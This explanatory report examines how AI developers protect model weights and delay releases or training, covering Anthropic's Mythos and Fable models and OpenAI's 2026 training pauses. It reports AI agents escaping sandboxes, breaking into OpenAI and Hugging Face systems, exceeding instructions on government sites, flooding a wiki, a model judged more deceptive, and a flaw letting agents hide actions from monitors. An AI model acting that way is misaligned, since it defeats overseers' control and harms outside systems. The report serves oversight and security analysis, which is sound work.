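Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners for the programme of the same name: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

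By 2 June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

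Finding flaws now took less time than dealing with them. Partners and software maintainers had to check each flaw, report it to the right people, write a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so defenders had only a short head start.

### What limited release achieves

Limiting access reduces the number of people who can misuse a model. A few hundred vetted organisations are easier to monitor than millions of customers, and Anthropic can cut off any that misbehave. Limited access also gives software makers time to fix the flaws the model finds.

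Those repairs make theft somewhat less harmful, because a stolen copy of the model is less useful against software that has already been fixed. This is the main way Project Glasswing helps with weight security. The benefit is limited to software that partners have examined and users have updated, and a thief can attack other software instead.

But the weights had existed since February at the latest, and anyone who copied them could use the model without a place in the programme. Anthropic was using the model heavily for its own work. Partners could also reach it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so even a limited release involved several companies' systems. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thought misuse by people was probably the main near-term danger, and said he would worry very much about people stealing the model.

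### How well Anthropic protected the weights

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview under roughly the security it had adopted for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. That standard still did not cover attacks by employees with access to the systems that process the weights, or by states able to combine several new zero-day flaws into one attack. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the model, says that stopping these attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

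Several of the controls should hinder a thief who has stolen an employee's login. Only approved company devices can connect to systems that contain the weights, and staff with the most powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The systems reject sensitive requests from outside approved networks, even if the login is valid. Other controls prevent anyone from saving weights to storage outside the protected area.

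Mythos Preview weakens the distinction between states and other attackers. Combining new zero-day flaws used to take rare skills, so Anthropic could treat it as something states do, but a criminal gang with a similar model could attempt it too. If Anthropic was right that such models would soon be common, security designed for ordinary criminals would stop fewer attacks by criminals.

Anthropic also reported finding errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing the model. It didn't think they posed significant risks at this level of ability, but said the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models. It sometimes gave the model fairly sensitive internal access. Its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it trains and tests models, were also sometimes misconfigured in ways that might let a model this skilled escape.

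This level of security is hard to reconcile with the principle about training. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to sell to the public even with its own monitoring, which a thief would escape. Anthropic could reply that a leading state would gain less from the model than ordinary criminals would, because it already has expert hackers. That is plausible for a single attack, but a state could run thousands of copies at once, and much of the model's danger comes from its speed and low cost.

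### What is known about unauthorised access

Outsiders learned about Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, because a security lapse had left details of the model in a publicly accessible database. The lapse did not expose the model itself.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorized access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the anonymous source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The source said that the group had not used the model for hacking.

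One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which had leaked from Mercor, a company that provides training data. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed a very similar incident, which it had contained within 90 minutes. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key gave them several weeks of access to Anthropic's models, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview without its bioweapon filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April. This is probably the incident Bloomberg reported, since both involved contractors and Bloomberg published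 its story exactly two weeks after the model's announcement.

Anthropic could cut the contractors off so quickly only because they did not have the weights. It could not have switched off a stolen copy.

A more serious allegation remains unconfirmed. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House restricted access to Anthropic's newest models in June partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. The source did not establish which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the restrictions. In April, David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, had argued that if members of an online forum could get in, China already had. He was guessing, but the concern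 was reasonable. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of Mythos Preview.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. It launched Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners the same day. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

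Fable's safeguards are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. When they flag one, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

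A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote in its announcement about expanding Glasswing that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. At the launch, it said it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were now ready. Both statements could be true if the final tests finished that week, but the change was remarkably quick.

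Someone who stole the weights would have the model without these safeguards. In its launch announcement, Anthropic explains in detail why it considered the safeguards against misuse ready, but doesn't mention any improvement in weight security that was required before launch. Anthropic had limited access to prevent misuse, so better protection against misuse was enough to end the limit.

Three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied within hours by disabling both models for everyone, but the weights stayed where they were. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak. It said it had seen the method used to find a few minor, already known flaws that other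 public models could find without a jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that by 1 July the government had lifted the controls and Anthropic was restoring access.

Anthropic has kept this two-part arrangement. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available only to vetted security and life-science organisations, while the public can use Fable 5.2, the same model with more safeguards.

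### GPT-2, the first Claude and GPT-4

OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, for almost nine months. It announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It then released larger versions in stages, and published the full weights on 5 November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had already published a replica in August. Because OpenAI eventually published the weights itself, a theft would have made them available at most several months earlier.

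Anthropic delayed releasing the first Claude by about six months in 2022, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the company had been unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude was public, and Amodei thought that waiting had real commercial consequences for Anthropic. This is his own recollection, given in answer to a question about whether the company's mission was just marketing, but the delay did give up an opportunity that later proved extremely valuable.

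GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. Some members of the public had access before the official release, because Microsoft was already using an early version in its Bing search engine in February. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI said it had spent more than six months making the model safer and better aligned. Such work is also part of making a good product, so it is hard to say how much of the seven months, if any, was a delay.

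### OpenAI's open-weight model

In 2025 OpenAI planned to release a model whose weights anyone could download. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release in June, saying that researchers had made an unexpected discovery, and again on 11 July, saying that the model needed more safety tests. He explained that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. The company released two versions, called gpt-oss, on 5 August.

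Altman's reason applies equally to theft, so this is the older case closest to the principle. OpenAI had to consider what people could do with the weights if it had no control over them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained the larger version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than OpenAI o3, a model the company had rated below its High threshold. A developer could run the same test on a model it plans to keep secret, to find out how much harm a thief could do and how much security the weights need.

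### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI, which had already delayed the first Astra model, released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead.

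This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a planned release because of a model's own behaviour. Unless OpenAI deleted the weights, someone could still steal them. A thief who wanted the model for hacking might not mind that it was deceptive, or might hope to train the deception out of it.

### Delays with other causes

Developers keep some finished models unreleased for ordinary reasons. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work. The company told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

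Google, Meta and xAI also delayed models in 2026, but reports at the time attributed the delays to performance or infrastructure, so they shouldn't count as evidence that developers wait for security. A company that postpones a disappointing model is trying to make it more capable, which may make its weights more attractive to thieves.

The table shows the reasons developers gave, or that reports gave for them.

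| Model | How long the developer held it back | Weight security | Misuse | Alignment or uncertain safety | Commercial, technical or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | Almost nine months, February to November 2019 | No | Main reason | No | No |
| First Claude | About six months from 2022 | No | Not specified | Unsure of its safety properties | Reluctance to start a race |
| GPT-4 | About seven months, August 2022 to March 2023 | No | Part of the safety work | Part of the safety work | Ordinary product work may have overlapped |
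| OpenAI's open-weight model | Just over three weeks from 11 July 2025, after an earlier delay | No, but OpenAI could not recall published weights | Main reason in July | No | Unexpected research result in June |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No general release; a similar model followed after nine weeks | No | Main reason | One-day review before wide internal use | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September 2026 | No | No | Main reason | No |
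| Anthropic's Model 2 | No release planned | No | No | No | Ordinary research and development |
| Google, Meta and xAI models | Various delays in 2026 | No | No | No | Performance or infrastructure |

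## OpenAI's pauses in training in the summer and autumn of 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models in 2026, for two weeks in the summer and for about a week in September. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning (RL) run on hold until 28 August. Both pauses followed incidents in which its models reached systems they were not authorised to use. Most of the changes OpenAI made before resuming concerned containment, but in August it also made better protection of the weights a condition for continuing work on its Astra model.

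### July and August

During internal hacking tests in July, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. OpenAI responded by quarantining the weights of the unreleased model mainly responsible and delaying its frontier RL runs, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

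OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It also stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates this halt to July.

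RL poses a greater containment risk than pretraining because the model takes actions during RL, often by writing code and using tools. OpenAI did not say that it paused pretraining, which also produces weights worth stealing.

In early August, a separate concern arose over Astra, a model that had played no part in the July incident. It performed so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it was Critical for cyberattacks, the upper threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security controls and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Work that met them continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on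 its own model because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

By 18 August the two-week pause had ended, but the largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI also kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment research. Smaller-scale training and testing continued, partly to learn how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

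OpenAI held back its larger RL runs for future versions of Astra while it raised the safety and security standards for the systems they would run on. It restarted the largest run on 28 August. The pause was fairly close to the principle that security should come before training, because the finished weights of those versions did not exist yet. How close is unclear, because OpenAI described the largest run as "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" it. If the run had already begun, there were partly trained weights to steal during the pause.

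### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It relied on both benchmarks and tests by experts.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used far less text. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack.

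Experts then tried the model on a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that could run commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because Astra had to find the flaws itself.

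OpenAI ran the benchmark tests with the access it gives to approved defenders, so the results show more capability than an ordinary customer could get from Astra. They are a better guide to what someone who stole the model could do with it once OpenAI's safeguards no longer applied.

In the same assessment, OpenAI said that during development and before release it had to guard against malicious people using Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions nobody had authorised. It listed refusals, automatic filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts as protections against malicious use. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The assessment does not mention theft or protecting the model's weights.

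### The September pause

On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in its network restrictions and used it to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI announced a new pause around 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so the pause lasted about six days unless it began before the announcement.

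During this pause, OpenAI stopped RL training and also stopped evaluating its most capable models and running them with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It planned to resume once it had confirmed that its fixes worked and had attacked its own defences again. It would not resume training the model that had escaped, but would start a fresh run with additional work on alignment.

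The incident tested the monitoring that OpenAI had introduced over the summer. In the earlier case, one of its teams had noticed models reaching the internet without permission in late May, but OpenAI did not begin halting the hacking tests until 19 July. Detection was much faster this time. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, which was much too long, before someone stopped it by hand.

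Before resuming training, OpenAI blocked internet access during frontier training and had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the new environments. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run code on other people's systems. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed more than three weeks earlier. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI's staff could also use the most advanced models again.

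### What OpenAI required before work could resume

OpenAI added requirements in stages between July and October. The table separates those that protect weights from those that contain models.

| Requirement | What it involves | Weight security or containment |
|---|---|---|
| Workload isolation | Stronger sandboxes for code that models write and for software that models could compromise | Containment |
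| Network isolation | Barriers between riskier work and the internet, so that one break-in does not open a way out | Mainly containment, but it also closes some routes for copying out weights |
| Continuous security testing | Fewer shared services and permanent access rights, better logs, and simulated attacks by AI models | Both |
| Weight protection | Stronger protection and encryption for more capable models, and tighter control of access to weights | Weight security |
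| Monitoring | Automatic checks on what models do and on their reasoning | Mainly containment, but it could also catch a model stealing data |
| Offline training, from October | No internet access for frontier training | Mainly containment |

OpenAI gave the most detail about monitoring. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. From August, OpenAI required this for all RL training and evaluation with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for every other use of Astra with tools.

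OpenAI was least specific about how it would protect its model weights. In its announcement of 7 August, it included "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" in a list of stricter controls, and in its report of 26 August it promised further control of access to weights. It did not explain in either document what the protections are or which thieves they should stop, so an outsider cannot tell whether they would have moved OpenAI up RAND's security scale. In December the best outside estimate was still SL3 or slightly below, although the reviews it was based on may have missed some recent changes.

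Containment helps protect weights in some cases. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A model with that much access could steal weights, and stronger sandboxes make it harder for a model to gain such access. Cutting the connection between training systems and the internet should also slow a hacker who has already broken in. But a sandbox does little to stop an employee with permission to copy the weights, or an intruder who reaches a copy stored elsewhere.

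The pauses were therefore mainly about containment and secondarily about alignment. OpenAI kept the large RL run on hold partly to collect more evidence that its models behaved as intended. After the July incident, it also began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents. One of its tests used decoy targets to check whether models would attack the systems around them instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, when run without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

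OpenAI's later publications have the same emphasis. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company's October account of the changes, is about offline environments, isolation and the ways OpenAI's agents tried to escape. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes sandboxing models as the safeguard for the research stage.

The main exception is the controls of 7 August, which included weight protection. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet them, so it may have paused some work because the weights were not secure enough, but it has not said whether it did. Any such pause would have come too late to meet the principle in full, because Astra's weights already existed.

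### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios described OpenAI's slowdown in August as required by the framework, but OpenAI did not fully halt development. From 7 August to 1 September, it continued some work on a model that it thought might be Critical. It restarted its largest RL run four days before it decided that Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

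Testing takes weeks, and a developer that waits for a firm conclusion before halting training can spend those weeks making a Critical model more capable. OpenAI would therefore have a poor defence if it replied that the duty to halt did not apply until 1 September because, until then, it had only failed to rule out the danger. Anthropic handled the same uncertainty better in 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protection without waiting for a firm conclusion.

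A better defence is that OpenAI had already specified stricter controls on 7 August and allowed only work that met them, so the halt could have been very short or unnecessary. However, OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks. This suggests that the controls were still incomplete when it announced the slowdown, whereas the framework requires working safeguards during development.

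OpenAI's conduct fits a loose reading of its framework but probably not a strict one. In some ways it was more careful than the framework requires, since it acted before it was sure about Astra and quarantined the weights of the model behind the July incident. Nobody outside the company can judge whether it met the framework's requirements for preventing theft of model weights, because it has not published the security standard that a Critical model's weights must meet.

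### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said in August that meeting the new standards had taken substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had moved staff to security, safety and alignment. It gave no figures for any of this.

The only continuing cost OpenAI estimated is monitoring, which it said adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computing power used to run the model. The percentage increase for a whole RL run is smaller, because the run also needs computing power to update the model's weights, and OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. Even so, monitoring is a large permanent expense for a company that uses tools in much of its training.

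Experts told Fortune in early August that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is much less than the cost of training a frontier model. The delay to frontier training probably cost much more than the investigation, but nobody has published an estimate.

In a joint statement on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that the September pause in training and evaluating the company's most capable models had hurt the company competitively, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report. They wanted shared safety standards so that more careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. Their main proposal, as Constantin (2026) describes it in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*,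 was for developers to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes and to have safeguards in place before each increase.

The claim is plausible, because even six days without training matter to a company competing with others that have similar models. But it is hard to separate the effect of the September pause from the effect of OpenAI's decision, reported on 28 September, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour in alignment tests. OpenAI also had a reason to emphasise the setback, because it was arguing for standards that would also bind its competitors.

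### What outsiders doubted

Frank Landymore responded sarcastically to the November statement in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), where he suggested that Altman, as head of one of the largest AI developers, was well placed to act on his own worry. This is a little unfair, because OpenAI had already paused twice. TechCrunch more usefully pointed out that OpenAI's September pause came only after a series of security incidents, whereas Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay it announced on the same day as the statement. A company that stops only after something goes wrong is not following a rule about what must be in place before training. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra in August is a partial counterexample, since tests of the model's abilities prompted it, although the company was still dealing with the July incident.

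There is also little independent evidence that the fixes work. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this when they published their findings in October, according to BNN Bloomberg.

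Outsiders also depend on OpenAI to report its own incidents. In September it admitted that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had just published a report describing about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

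No government made OpenAI stop or decided when it could resume. According to Condon, President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

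## Anthropic's delay of a training run in November 2026

Anthropic planned to start pretraining its next frontier model in November 2026 but postponed the run until January, primarily to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. This is the closest known match to the principle that security should come before training, because Anthropic delayed the run before the weights existed and cited their security as a reason. Anthropic has not said publicly how secure the weights must be before the run can start, and it will judge its own progress.

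### What Anthropic delayed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced the relevant passage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time, and had therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. He said that neither a safety or security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

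He called six weeks very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

Amodei gave two reasons for the delay, and it isn't clear whether weight security alone would have been enough. This may become clearer in January. If Anthropic is satisfied with its alignment work by then but still waits for better security, it will be following the principle more clearly than it has so far.

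Some reports confused the delay with a postponed release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) said that Anthropic was delaying the model's public release and limiting its use by employees. But the model whose training Anthropic delayed does not exist yet, so it cannot be released or used. CNN's report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), led with a pause in releases, which is real but separate from the training delay. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), described the training delay correctly.

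### The other measures in the essay

Amodei announced several other restrictions in the same essay. The table sets them beside the training delay.

| Measure | What Anthropic is holding back | Effect on the risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of the next pretraining run | The creation of new weights | There are no weights to steal until the run starts |
| Pause in general releases | Public access to new frontier models, until its misuse classifiers (filters that detect harmful requests) improve | Little, because the weights already exist |
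| Limited internal deployment of one frontier model | Full use by staff and internal systems, during further testing and work on monitoring | Some, if fewer people and machines can reach the weights |
| 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | Little, because the weights exist throughout the wait |
| Staff transfers | Work on making models more capable | Helps to the extent that people move to security |

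The pause in releases delayed some launches, but Anthropic didn't withdraw any model that customers were already using. Its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, had come out on 9 November, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

The 14-day wait is an experiment and will apply to each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It is meant as a first step towards preventing models from building better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic can still use the new model for safety, security and alignment work during the two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait.

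The staff transfers are probably the largest sacrifice among these measures after the training delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities team leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). No published breakdown shows how many will work on protecting weights.

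### From calling for coordination to acting alone

In September, in the first of his two essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, which he thought every frontier developer should treat as if it had happened to them. No incident prompted the November delay, but the attack had helped persuade him that the industry should slow down.

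At that stage Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. It left limits on the pace of progress to coordination between companies, with government support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the same position in the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October for its stock market listing, and concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone. He also noted that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if it didn't succeed in using AI to improve AI.

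About a month later, Anthropic announced that it had slowed down on its own, at least for one run. This was a notable change, because in February the company had withdrawn its promise to stop training and said that stopping wouldn't help anyone. But Amodei has not returned to the old promise, and the announcement doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay its next run. He still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

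In his September essay, Amodei also explains why he had not supported slowing down in 2023. He had asked what developers would do with the extra time, and thought the models of that period were too weak to teach them much about alignment. Extra time has always had a more concrete use in weight security, because engineers can isolate networks, restrict access and repair known flaws before a dangerous model exists.

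### The security work and who will judge it

Anthropic now requires highly restricted computing environments for training and running its most sensitive frontier models, EconoTimes reported. In October, it had planned to run finished models in isolated environments. Adding training is important because it also protects partly trained weights.

The company also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is weak evidence of how hard the weights are to steal, since most of the issues may have been minor and a capable attacker needs only a few serious ones that remain.

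A third project is to replace other companies' software with Anthropic's own code, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). Attackers often enter a company through a supplier's product, so this removes some ways to reach the weights. It also makes Anthropic responsible for finding all the flaws in code that fewer outsiders have examined.

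Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Satisfaction with progress is a weak test, because a company can make good progress in six weeks and still be far from the security its next model needs. In the passage announcing the delay, Amodei doesn't name one of RAND's levels or a class of attacker that the new security should stop.

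Anthropic has set itself clearer tests for other work. One goal was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding them. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September, and recorded the goal as complete on 6 October in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It also judged this result itself, but it had said in advance what it would measure. It could set a similarly clear test for weight security by asking a named outside team to try to steal a decoy file the same size as the weights, and publishing only whether the team succeeded.

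Outsiders may help judge the security. METR, SecureBio (a nonprofit focused on biological threats) and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. In Amodei's plan, such evaluators verify that a developer follows its safety practices and commitments. They could check whether the run was really due to begin in November, and whether the promised security is in place when it starts. But as far as is publicly known, Anthropic hasn't given them a veto over the start of the run.

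### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

On 10 November, in the same month as the delay, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It met the threshold under the policy's second test, a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the prospectus. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Eight days later it said that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement. The safety report on Claude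 Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. This can be consistent with the company having met the threshold, because the safety report covers a single model and the company's judgement was about where it expected its research to go.

Acting on a forecast is the right approach if security is to come before training, because by the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the weights of the models responsible already exist. However, Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

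For models past this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security near SL4, at least one level above the best outside estimate of Anthropic's own security. Anthropic is very unlikely to close that gap in six weeks, and it aims to complete most of its planned security improvements by 1 July 2027, almost six months after the delayed run may begin. Unless Anthropic makes the delay much longer, its next model will probably begin training with less protection than the company recommends for such models.

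Anthropic's policy still contains two promises to delay development of such models, one for when it is clearly ahead and another for when all its competitors are careful. Neither seems to explain the November decision. Amodei said that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests he doesn't think Anthropic has a clear lead. He described the delay as the company's choice, and the passage about it doesn't mention the threshold. The delay looks like a voluntary act of the kind Anthropic said in April that it might consider.

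#### METR's assessment

METR had published its own findings on 5 November. A small team had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

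In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, just short of the doubling in the policy, as Zinner reported. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic was about four months late in saying so, and a thief could have taken such a model during that time.

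Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, and it applies more strongly to the model weights, because the models doing the research would help a competitor much more than a description of how Anthropic's research has sped up.

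### Break-ins and an arrest that autumn

Two events in October showed how outsiders and employees might get close to valuable secrets, though nobody is known to have taken model weights in either.

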